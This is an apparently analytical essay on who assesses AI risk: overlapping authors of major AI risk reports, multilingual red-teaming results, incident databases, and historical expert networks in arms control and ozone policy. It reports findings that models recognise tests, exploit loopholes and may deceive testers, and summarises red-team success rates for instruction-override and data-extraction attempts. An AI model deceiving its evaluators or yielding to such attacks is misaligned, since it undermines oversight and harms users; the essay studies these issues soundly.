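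Where a risk panel's members work is a more reliable guide than where they come from to whether its evidence and contacts are geographically concentrated. Their origin is still a useful sign of whether any of them knows how a harm would play out in a particular country. A panel needs people who both come from and work in countries outside the main AI centers, and only two or three of the eight African members clearly do. With over 2,600 applicants, the UN could appoint more such people without lowering its standards.

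### The same people in several documents

The Safety Report came out in February 2026, the Delphi study of 272 experts in June and the UN Panel's report in July. All three treat cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities as serious risks, but their lists of contributors overlap, so their findings are not fully independent.

| Person | Safety Report | UN Panel | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Co-chair | – |
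| Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior advisers | Members | – |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee | Member | – |
| Amandeep Gill | UN's nominee | Coordinator of the secretariat | – |
| Aleksandra Korolova | – | Member | Co-author |
| Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Malcolm Murray, Jessica Newman, Kwan Yee Ng, Patricia Paskov | Writers | – | Co-authors |

These numbers are small compared with the size of each group. Four of the UN Panel's 40 members had a role in the Safety Report. Six of the 272 experts in the Delphi study would have little effect on its averages, even if all six gave extreme answers. The overlap matters more among chairs, because a chair can influence a report's outline and the order of its subjects. The Panel's 40 members did elect Bengio and his co-chair, though, at their first meeting in March 2026.

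Shared sources are probably more important than shared people. The United Nations panel cites the 2026 Safety Report seven times under two different reference numbers, so a count of its references would include the report twice. At least six of the Safety Report's writers also wrote other works that the panel cites. Three of the panel's six charts use data from Epoch AI, where Anson Ho, another of the report's writers, works. Saeri and colleagues open the Delphi study by citing the Safety Report's catalogue of threats. Even research on Chinese experts comes partly from the same group, since Singer led the Carnegie Endowment's study of how China's safety institute came about.

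Scientists normally cite each other, and a panel should consider the most thorough review of its subject. This becomes a problem when officials count the documents as independent assessments. If the errors of the three documents had a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula for effective sample size would make them equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 independent assessments.

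Some of the UN Panel's conclusions are more independent of the Safety Report than others. The panel took one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", directly from the report. The dilemma is that policymakers who act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may act too late. The panel's use of this idea adds almost nothing to the evidence for it. Its warnings about loss of control add somewhat more to the evidence for that risk, because 36 panel members, including people from Russia, China, Uganda and Iran, had no named role in the Safety Report and could have objected.

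### What the two reports conclude

| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Rapid but uneven across tasks | Faster than the ability to measure or govern it |
| Testing | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes | The same, and models may deceive testers |
| Loss of control | A section of its own | A growing risk as AI agents act with less oversight |
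| Biological weapons | A section of its own | A gap in the evidence, with military uses excluded |
| Bias, privacy, environment | Outside the scope | Covered, with emphasis on poorer countries |
| Benefits | Mentioned briefly | Covered at length for health, education and farming |
| Existing safeguards | Mostly voluntary | Over 40 types, rarely tested for effectiveness |

The two reports agree most closely on the technical questions. Both describe models that recognise when someone is testing them, and both say that evidence on risks arrives more slowly than new abilities. On loss of control, the UN Panel's language is hardly milder than the safety community's. The panel reports that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It also warns that the gap between abilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic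 outcomes". Unlike the 2023 statement that Bengio signed, the panel's text does not mention human extinction.

They treat biological weapons differently, but their statements can both be true. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons. The UN Panel accepts that AI is lowering the expertise required, but concludes that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the danger. The General Assembly barred the panel from dealing with military AI, so its members had less room to discuss weapons.

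The assessments differ most clearly in whose harm receives attention. The UN Panel emphasises that AI risks fall unequally on people and countries, and that countries without their own computing power or testing facilities depend on systems they cannot inspect. It devotes separate passages to children's rights, deepfake abuse of women, and the loss of a "shared reality" as false content spreads. Ressa, who has worked on false information for years, may have contributed to the prominence of that last subject, although the panel's wider membership and broader mandate would also explain much of it.

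Although the panel has a broad membership, its members acknowledge that research on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. For example, they report that employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The results differ even between these two rich countries, and the panel warns that policy based on such studies may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Members from Uganda or Brazil can notice that their countries are missing from the data, but they cannot carry out the missing studies in three months.

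The reports also differ in how much policy advice they give. Bengio and colleagues make no specific recommendations. The UN Panel has a similar mandate, to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but its members call for legal incentives for companies to build safer systems and describe a UN-based forum as a promising place for continuous dialogue on AI. Readers may reasonably treat the forum suggestion with more caution than the panel's scientific findings, since the panel is itself a UN body.

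### Responses from China, India and Africa

When the panel launched its report, Guterres told governments that "the science is here" and that they should not wait (UN News, 2026). Governments and commentators in China, India and Nigeria have mostly responded by asking who will benefit from AI and who will have a say in its rules.

At the February vote, China's delegate urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) similarly praised the panel for putting developing countries at the centre of governance and treating them as more than recipients of technology. It also welcomed the panel's attention to Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

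The Fudan commentators pointed to concentration in the panel's funding, which a count of its members does not capture. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American foundation, and the commentators observed that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many bodies that are supposed to serve the developing world. They wanted such support to bring shared ownership, not only other people's agendas. They also asked for more work on chip export controls, which are on China's official list of dangers but which the panel barely discusses. Their proposals match Chinese policy, but that does not make their point about funding wrong.

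Chinese commentary on the Safety Report has been less critical. China Daily quoted Bengio's remark that working with the report's many experts had been a reason for hope, and noted that the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote one of the Safety Report's three forewords, ahead of the Delhi summit where India showcased the report. Vaishnaw endorsed tests for dangerous capabilities, but added that for India and other developing countries safety depends on inclusion and on institutions that are ready for AI. Vaishnaw also asked for open models and fair access to computing power and data. The foreword lists the concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews, although it has no section of its own among the report's eight risks.

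Evidence of African responses is thin. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026), by the Nigerian civil society group Media Rights Agenda, presents the UN report mainly as a warning about inequality. Its summary begins with the panel's finding that people will not share the benefits of AI equally unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and cooperation. This is only one organisation's view, but its emphasis matches that of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, which called in the February debate for those countries to be fairly included in AI governance.

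None of these responses disputes that AI models can deceive their testers or help with cyberattacks. They ask that access to AI and the ability to test it get the same priority as preventing catastrophe. The UN Panel included that request in its findings, but in the Safety Report most of it appears in a minister's foreword.

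## Tests of AI systems and records of harm outside English-speaking countries

Tests of AI systems can show whether risk assessors overlook real hazards, because a model's answer to a question in Swahili does not depend on any expert's opinion of the danger. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, chatbots were usually somewhat less safe in other languages than in English, but the gap varied with the model and the type of harm, and sometimes they were less safe in English. A bigger problem is that most test questions were first written in English, so they can miss harms that have no English counterpart.

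The United Nations panel acknowledged that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. It also found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable training text, and that safeguards against misuse may not fit how people use AI locally. For the finding on unsafe outputs, it cites a 2024 paper on multilingual safety and a 2025 paper on machine translation in healthcare. Both are older than the current models, and the second is about translation errors, so the finding needs support from other tests.

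### Four multilingual tests

An international network of government bodies, including the AI safety institutes of Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya and Britain, has run two of the largest tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task.

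Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised two more tests, in which people from several Asian countries tried to provoke bad behaviour from AI systems. The results are in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) and *Challenge Report* (2026).

| Test | Models | Languages | Size | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test of chatbots, to February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | English and 9 others | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | Crime, privacy, intellectual property, attempts to override a model's instructions |
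| Joint test of agents, 2025 | One closed, one open | English and 8 others | 156 tasks per language | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information |
| First Singapore challenge, late 2024 | Four, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 | English and 9 others | 362 testers | Cultural bias |
| Second Singapore challenge, January 2026 | SEA-LION v4 and Gemma 3 | English and 12 others | Over 80 testers | Data leaks |

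Together the four tests covered 18 languages besides English. Swahili was the only African language among them, and none of the tests covered Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. According to the United Nations panel, people speak more than 7,000 languages, and over 1,000 of these already have the data and digital foundations AI developers would need to include them.

### How large the gap is

In the chatbot test, speakers of each language judged whether the answers were safe and relevant. They accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The other languages mostly scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The gap between the two models was about as large, so the choice of model mattered roughly as much as the choice of language.

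The gap between languages was widest when testers tried to make a model ignore its instructions. In Japan's own run of the test, these attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other model 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. South Korea's reviewers compared Korean with English and found 127 cases in which such an attempt worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English.

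On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages. Its acceptance rate was about eight percentage points below the best language's for one model and 14 points below for the other. Canada's reviewers found that the models were as likely to give a bad answer in English and a good one in Cantonese as the reverse.

The agent test showed even less of a pattern. Agents handled about 40% of the tasks safely in English and about 35% across all languages. With two models and 156 tasks each, the English figure has a margin of error of about five points, as large as the lead. Only one of the two models did better in English. Agents also commonly lost points for failing to complete harmless tasks, so the scores do not measure safety alone.

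Kenya's reviewers reported that the two agents handled Swahili fraud tasks safely 49% and 16% of the time. The average, about 32%, is close to the 35% that Seah and colleagues found for fraud across all languages, so the Kenyan government has much the same reasons to worry about these agents as the British government does.

The second Singapore challenge compared languages more directly, because the same people attempted identical tasks in English and in their own language. The testers, who included AI researchers, security specialists and linguists, tried to extract hidden information from simulated AI applications. IMDA sorted their attempts into four types. Three types succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English, by one to 31 percentage points, while the fourth succeeded less often, at 26% compared with 38% in English. Practice may have affected the comparison, because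 testers already knew a task's structure when they attempted it a second time.

Weaknesses found in one language did not reliably appear in others. Early in the challenge, Vietnamese testers found an approach that exposed a weakness, but it did not produce comparable results in other regional languages, such as Malay. A developer therefore cannot assume that a fix made in English, or even in Vietnamese, works in other languages.

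These results only partly support the UN panel's finding. They show that English scores do not reliably predict scores in other languages, but they do not show that English consistently ranks first. The joint tests relied mainly on a single run per language. All the named models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Who judges the answers

Human reviewers are expensive, so developers often use a second AI model to grade the answers. Vij and colleagues compared one such automated judge with human reviewers. Their verdicts differed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in English. One common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

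The Japanese results show how this affects a safety score. On one set of 400 prompts, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model. The automated judge caught 41 of them and rejected no answer that the humans had accepted, so the automated score was 90%, compared with 80% from the humans. For the second model, the judge caught only 11 of 30 unacceptable answers. A developer who relied on the automated judge would have missed about half of the unacceptable answers from the first model and nearly two-thirds from the second, even though the test was in Japanese.

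Automated judges did even worse when evaluating agents. In Swahili, two of them disagreed with the Kenyan reviewers on about 40% of tasks. Human judgments also vary. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Tests reduce the role of opinion in risk assessment, but people still have to decide what counts as harmful.

Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the country as well as the language. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers according to the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Neither India nor Iran took part in the joint tests, although Telugu and Farsi were among the languages tested.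 The tests therefore provide more evidence about how models handle these languages than about the harms that people in India or Iran face.

### Harms that translation does not reveal

Before testing began in the first Singapore challenge, 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, agreed on the most important kinds of bias in each country. The Indian group added caste, and the South Korean group added physical appearance. Several groups named prejudice about the part of the country a person comes from. A test limited to race, religion and gender would miss these biases.

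Testers acted as ordinary users and flagged answers they considered biased. Trained annotators confirmed 3,222 of the 5,313 flagged answers, or about 61%. Simple questions, such as which Chinese city was the richest or which South Korean province had the prettiest people, were enough to produce biased answers.

According to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*, annotators confirmed bias in two out of three of the regional-language answers that testers had flagged, and in close to half of the flagged English answers. Because the figures exclude unflagged answers, they do not measure how often the models' answers were biased overall. The difference between languages may also partly reflect how readily testers flagged answers in each. The study is better evidence that these biases exist, and that people from the countries concerned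 can find them, than of how common they are.

### A scam that an English test would miss

As an example of a harm that safeguards built elsewhere may not fit, the United Nations panel describes a hypothetical AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms and local languages. Mobile money lets people store and send money through a phone account without a bank. A fraudster could, for instance, use a chatbot to write Swahili text messages that appear to come from a relative or the payment service.

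A test designed in English would probably cover different situations from one designed in another language. In the English version of the agent test, for example, one fraud task was to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. Translating that task into Swahili would show whether the agent refuses a Swahili request for American identity fraud, but not whether it recognises a fake message about a mobile money transfer.

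An automated judge could grade a test wrongly even if the scenario were right. It would need to know how a real payment service writes to its customers and whether a Kenyan would find the message convincing. An assessor would also have to decide how serious the harm is, and a loss that seems small in San Francisco could be a family's savings in rural Tanzania.

Local testers can fill this gap by writing their own tasks. Kenya's testers wrote ten of the nearly 80 fraud tasks in the agent test, including some on phishing and impersonation, and the rest came from existing public test sets. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how often an agent would help a fraudster, but they can cover situations that the other test writers did not think of.

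### Databases of AI incidents

Assessors can also learn about harms from databases of AI incidents, including those that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain. These databases depend heavily on published reports, especially news stories, so incident counts by country partly reflect where journalists cover AI and which languages the compilers can read.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose AI scams harm 1,000 people in each of two countries. In the first, journalists report one case in 50 and the database picks up 90% of the reports, producing 18 entries. In the second, journalists report one case in 200 and the database picks up only 20% of the reports because few are in English, producing one entry. The first country would seem to have 18 times as many incidents, although scams harmed the same number of people in both.

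The press also covers some kinds of harm more than others. A death that leads to a lawsuit against a well-known company is more likely to reach a database than a mistranslated instruction from a clinic. The United Nations panel describes machine translations into or from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A patient harmed by such an error might never learn that a machine had made it.

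Official reporting could fill some of the gaps in records of harm, but it may first widen the difference between regions. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, which will improve European records. The same panel notes that developers in poorer countries rely on open models to adapt AI to local needs. The developers who release open models cannot see how people use downloaded copies, so harms from those models may be missing from both company data and the press.

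A country may have few recorded AI incidents because harm goes unrecorded or because people use AI less, so a short list is weak evidence of how much harm AI does there. User surveys, or complaint records from hospitals and payment services, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### What these tests say about catastrophe

The four multilingual tests covered harms that existing models could already cause, such as fraud, bias and leaks of personal data. They provide little evidence about whether experts misjudge the probability of rare catastrophes. For example, a model that leaks a customer's details in Thai has a weak safeguard, but the leak does not show how likely the model is to help someone build a weapon or to escape human control.

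*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages, and that tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are especially concentrated in English. Few people have both the necessary scientific knowledge and native fluency in another language, and export controls can restrict who may see the test questions.

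This gap could make assessors underrate the danger from misuse. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages, so testing a model in English may not reveal everything it can provide. The danger also depends on local conditions, because an answer that adds little risk in a country with strict controls on biological materials could give real help to an attacker in a country without them. However, Vij and colleagues found more invented or meaningless answers in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, which would make a model less useful to attackers as well as other users.

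According to the Forum, the International AI Safety Report calls multilingual safety an underdeveloped area of research. The report's writers worked mostly in North America and Europe, but they still noticed the lack of tests in languages other than English. They had no results to report because nobody had run those tests.

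## How expert networks shaped arms control, Mediterranean pollution and ozone agreements

Political scientists have studied three agreements in which a small network of specialists helped change the policies of other states: the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the 1975 plan to clean up the Mediterranean Sea, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In each case most of the leading experts worked in a few countries, as AI experts do now. Other governments still cooperated, usually after their own specialists had taken up the ideas or someone had offered to help with the cost.

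All three studies treat the experts as an epistemic community, Peter Haas's term for a network of experts who share beliefs and a policy aim. Critics dispute how much the experts mattered in each case.

### Missile defence

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American strategists concluded that these defences would make both countries less safe.

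For example, suppose each country has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80% of the other's. The victim would have 200 left to fire back, enough to make the attack a disaster for the attacker. If both countries then built defences that could stop 200 warheads, the attacker could stop the entire reply. Each government would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, which would make war more likely. To be sure of landing 200 warheads after an attack, each country would need 400 to survive, and therefore an arsenal of 2,000, twice as many as before.

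*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces this reasoning to a community of American experts at universities, in government and at research institutes such as the RAND Corporation in California. Its several factions agreed on enough to act together against their rivals. No two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders based their expectations of one on the experts' theories and models, much as people do today with an AI catastrophe. The US government then took the community's ideas into its negotiations with Moscow, and in Adler's account the treaty grew from them.

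The ideas also spread through unofficial meetings. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both blocs and from non-aligned countries to meet in Pugwash, Canada. At the time Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. The Pugwash Conferences became regular, and contacts made there led to smaller private meetings. One such group met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1964. Jeremy Stone, then a young researcher, had written a paper against missile defences, and the group offered $1,000 for a presentation because its members knew the subject was important but had no paper of their own, as Stone recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*.

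Both sides sent people with access to power. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The Soviet members included Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A membership list from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, also includes Lev Artsimovich, a physicist who held a senior post in the Academy. *Arms Control Physics*, by the American physicist von Hippel, credits Millionshchikov and Artsimovich with helping to change their government's position.

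In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the case against missile defences when American leaders made it at a summit. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

#### How strong the evidence is

The fullest account of the Soviet side is *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. He used Russian archives and interviews, and concluded that foreign scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial role because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. While working on the book, he said that the archives held less than one might hope, according to notes of the conversation in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

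Rani tested this account link by link in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum. The evidence becomes weaker at each step:

1. American scientists came to distrust missile defences. They did so on their own, before they raised the subject with Soviet colleagues.
2. They persuaded Soviet scientists. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who had met him before and after thought that these meetings had changed his mind.
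3. The Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders. They knew people close to the leadership, but there is very little evidence that they appealed to it directly. Leaders may have heard the argument in other ways, since officials kept watch on the delegation and one Soviet participant was a KGB agent.
4. The leaders agreed to limits for this reason. Rani thinks it equally likely that Soviet technical advisers had given up on the defences. The leaders could then have traded away a useless weapon for an agreement that they wanted anyway.

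The evidence that Pugwash changed the minds of Soviet scientists is much stronger than the evidence that it produced the treaty. Rani nevertheless calls the treaty a big win for unofficial diplomacy. A reader on the forum rightly objected that this is hard to reconcile with even odds on the last step.

Governments also had strategic motives. According to the National Security Archive, President Nixon's officials valued the treaty because it could help check the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models, including Evangelista's, of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few bare accounts of the country's economic constraints. Experts could still play a role, because a limit on defences serves a country's interest only if its leaders believe that defences are useless or dangerous, and leaders who were not physicists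 had to get that belief from someone else.

#### A one-way exchange

Rani found no sign that the Pugwash meetings produced new policy ideas. The Americans arrived with an argument and tried to convince the Soviets of it. Soviet military plans still called for striking first if an American attack seemed imminent, so the argument was probably unfamiliar to many of the Soviet scientists. Cooperation followed on terms that American experts had framed.

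In the 1980s, when President Reagan wanted to build a defence against missiles, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* in Physics Today, they recalled how American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that such defences were futile, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The letter also suited the Soviet government, which wanted to stop Reagan's programme, so it is only moderate evidence that the earlier talks had been decisive.

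The structure of the Soviet state affected how much influence foreign ideas could have. *The Paradox of State Strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in Moscow in the 1980s on nuclear testing and strategic defences. After 1989 its members could campaign more freely but achieved less. In a centralised state, outsiders struggle to reach the few people who make decisions, but once persuaded, those people can act with little opposition. Chinese academics who advise their government on AI may be in a similar position, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety use much the same method as Pugwash.

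The case offers little evidence about countries without experts, because the Soviet Union had some of the world's best physicists, who could check the American calculations. The treaty bound only the two superpowers. Britain and France had small nuclear arsenals that were effective only if Soviet defences were weak, so the result affected them, but they did not take part in the negotiations.

### The Mediterranean

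In February 1975, 16 Mediterranean governments met in Barcelona and adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, a programme of research and treaties that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had prepared. The governments included Israel and several Arab states, as well as Greece and Turkey, which had come close to war over Cyprus the year before. They first agreed on rules for dumping at sea and for emergencies such as oil spills. In 1980 they agreed on rules for pollution from the land, which was much more expensive to control.

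In *Do Regimes Matter?*, Haas (1989) examined why governments complied with the Mediterranean Action Plan. The experts were ecologists, marine scientists and UNEP officials who saw the sea as a single system that needed protection from every major source of pollution. Most of the best-equipped laboratories were in the richer northern countries, especially France. Many southern governments had few specialists and suspected that rich countries were using pollution control to keep them from building industries.

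UNEP set up a monitoring network of more than 80 laboratories around the Mediterranean, rather than asking French laboratories to survey the whole sea, and trained and equipped those in poorer states so that they could take part. Governments received measurements of their own waters from their own scientists, which were harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda. The scientists also gained equipment, foreign colleagues and a reputation, and ministries began to consult them.

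Algeria shows the change most clearly. In the early 1970s President Houari Boumediene said he opposed environmental protection if it meant less bread for Algerians, and the country at first stayed out of the convention that gave the plan legal force. Algeria joined in the early 1980s and passed a general environmental law in 1983. In Haas's account, Algerian specialists who had taken part in the plan helped change their government's position, and something similar happened in Egypt. Countries supported the plan more actively where the expert community had gained a firm place in the administration.

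Haas concludes that the agreement itself empowered the experts, who then pushed their governments towards stronger and broader rules. Experts usually persuade governments first and an agreement follows, but here a modest agreement came first and created many of the experts.

#### Other explanations for the Mediterranean plan

Powerful states can sometimes impose cooperation on their neighbours, but pressure from France, the strongest state in the region, would not explain why Algeria cooperated. Algeria had won independence from France in 1962 after a long war and had little wish to follow French advice. Tourism and fishing gave several governments a motive to clean up their beaches, whatever their scientists thought, but that motive existed before 1975, so it does not easily explain why positions changed afterwards.

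A more serious problem is that causation may run the other way. A government that already takes pollution seriously will hire ecologists and listen to them, so strong experts and strong support would appear together even if the experts had persuaded nobody. The Mediterranean study is less open to this objection than most because UNEP supplied the training and equipment, and offered them to reluctant governments too. The objection still partly applies because governments decided how much attention to give their newly trained scientists.

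Haas also measured what governments did rather than how clean the water became, and a state can ratify every protocol but still lack the money to treat its sewage.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it in a second reaction, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer.

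In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Haas (1992), in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who gathered the evidence, passed it on to governments and manufacturers, and helped both draft their policies.

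The national institutions that employed the ozone experts were mostly American. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members according to Haas, including two senior US State Department officials, scientists at NASA, and others at Harvard, Michigan and Irvine. It also lists one German and one British institute. As with the UN's AI panel, the members would look more varied if counted by origin rather than employer. Robert Watson of NASA was British, and Molina was born in Mexico.

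An American network was well placed because the largest producer of CFCs, DuPont, was American. Haas considers the network's influence on DuPont and the US government its most important achievement, because it changed the situation for every other government and company. A foreign firm that had planned to keep selling CFCs now faced an American government that wanted a treaty and a competitor that was working on substitutes, so the network did not have to convince everyone of the science.

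The British government did not readily follow its own experts on ozone. Joseph Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. But the British company ICI was a large producer of CFCs, and the government was among the most reluctant in Europe to accept deep cuts. Other interests outweighed the scientific evidence, at least until after the Montreal Protocol.

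#### Framing and brokers

In *Ozone Discourses*, Litfin (1994) disputes the idea that scientific agreement produced the Montreal Protocol. American and European negotiators drew different conclusions from the same scientific assessments, so the assessments alone cannot explain what they signed. The ozone hole alarmed the public, but when the treaty was signed in September 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the negotiators had formally agreed to leave it out of their calculations. Firm evidence came in the following months.

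Litfin argues that how people framed the evidence made the difference. The ozone hole made it easier to see uncertainty as a reason for caution, when industry had long presented it as a reason to wait. People whom Litfin calls knowledge brokers, many of them in agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, chose which of the scientists' findings to present to politicians and in what terms. For example, an official can ask how much ozone will be lost by 2050, which depends on disputed models, or how much chlorine the atmosphere will contain, which is simple arithmetic and makes deep cuts look necessary.

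Litfin describes a small group of experts who had few conventional political or economic resources but still persuaded most of the world's governments to phase out CFCs, partly by making politicians think in generations instead of election terms. Litfin disagrees with Haas about how they did it. If Haas is right, other governments should ask whether the scientists agree, but if Litfin is right, they also need to know who summarised the science and which summaries they rejected. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of the book, sides with Litfin and considers the epistemic-community account incomplete. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* credits such criticism with drawing attention to power and who holds it.

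Litfin's point applies directly to AI. Headline writers reported the AI Impacts result on extinction or loss of power as a chance that AI would wipe out humanity, which changed the message even though the experts were the same.

#### Companies and money

The influence of companies offers another explanation for the ozone agreement. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution, which gave the firms that controlled the technology unusual power. Scholars usually describe the Montreal Protocol as a case in which governments forced companies to innovate. Falkner thinks this is partly true but neglects how far the companies' own choices limited what governments could agree on. DuPont could support a treaty because it expected to sell the replacements for CFCs.

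The influence of experts is hard to separate from that of companies in the ozone case, since DuPont's managers changed their position partly in response to the science. But the scientific warning would probably have had less effect if there had been no substitutes for CFCs.

The experts' arguments alone did not persuade poorer countries to join. China and India, which had large populations and few refrigerators, did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They had contributed little to the damage and did not want to pay more for cooling. They joined in the early 1990s, after the parties had agreed in London to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for switching to other chemicals. *International Ozone Policies* (2012), a chapter by a researcher at Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, calls persuading developing countries to join one of the protocol's main innovations, since rich countries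 had caused most of the problem. In a later survey of pollution treaties, Haas likewise describes a bargain in which poorer countries accept environmental controls if rich countries pay much of the cost of the controls that benefit people elsewhere.

China and India accepted that ozone was thinning without needing a local scientist to tell them, but they objected over who should bear the cost. Chinese and Indian officials have responded similarly to the recent AI assessments.

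### What the theory leaves out

Twenty years after Haas's special issue, Cross reviewed research on the theory. Scholars had mostly studied single cases rather than comparing several, and had neglected communities of diplomats, judges and military officers. Cross proposes that scholars ask how strong a community is as well as whether it exists, and argues that its strength depends largely on internal cohesion. A community whose members share training and professional norms and meet often should have more influence than a loose group with the same knowledge.

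The AI safety community is strong on this measure, but the cohesion that makes it persuasive also means its members' agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Case selection is a problem for the theory as a whole. Scholars study the ABM Treaty, the Mediterranean plan and the Montreal Protocol because each ended in an agreement. Suppose that 30 expert networks tried to change international policy and three succeeded, all with the help of allies in other countries. If 25 of the 27 failures also had such allies, the allies explain very little, and studying only the three successes would not reveal this. A doctoral student of arms control raised the same concern about the Pugwash study. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much such dialogues can achieve at best, which the case can show, though it cannot show how much a typical dialogue achieves.

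Cross later studied groups of experts in European security institutions who had specialised knowledge but did not become epistemic communities, a kind of negative case that is rare in the literature. In an earlier study of nine European cases, Cross noted that Europe suits such communities unusually well because its governments share institutions and democratic values and their officials meet constantly. AI experts who want the United States and China to cooperate lack these advantages.

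Demortain (2017) doubts that any single community owns the knowledge behind a policy. International bureaucracies employ their own experts, collect their own data and draw on rival sources. UNEP fits this description well, since its officials designed the Mediterranean network and decided which laboratories to equip. In such cases it is hard to tell whether the experts influenced the organisation or it assembled the experts it wanted.

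### When a concentrated network produced cooperation

The three cases differ in what made other governments willing to cooperate.

| | Missile defence | Mediterranean | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the leading experts worked | United States | Richer northern states, especially France, and UNEP | Mainly the United States |
| Experts in the countries to be persuaded | Senior Soviet physicists | Scientists whom UNEP had trained and equipped | Present in Europe, fewer in poorer states |
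| Other reasons to agree | Wish for an arms deal, doubts about the technology | Tourism, fishing, free equipment | Substitutes, trade limits, financial help |
| Main doubt about the experts' role | Whether Soviet leaders listened | Whether willing governments chose the experts | Whether framing and industry mattered more |

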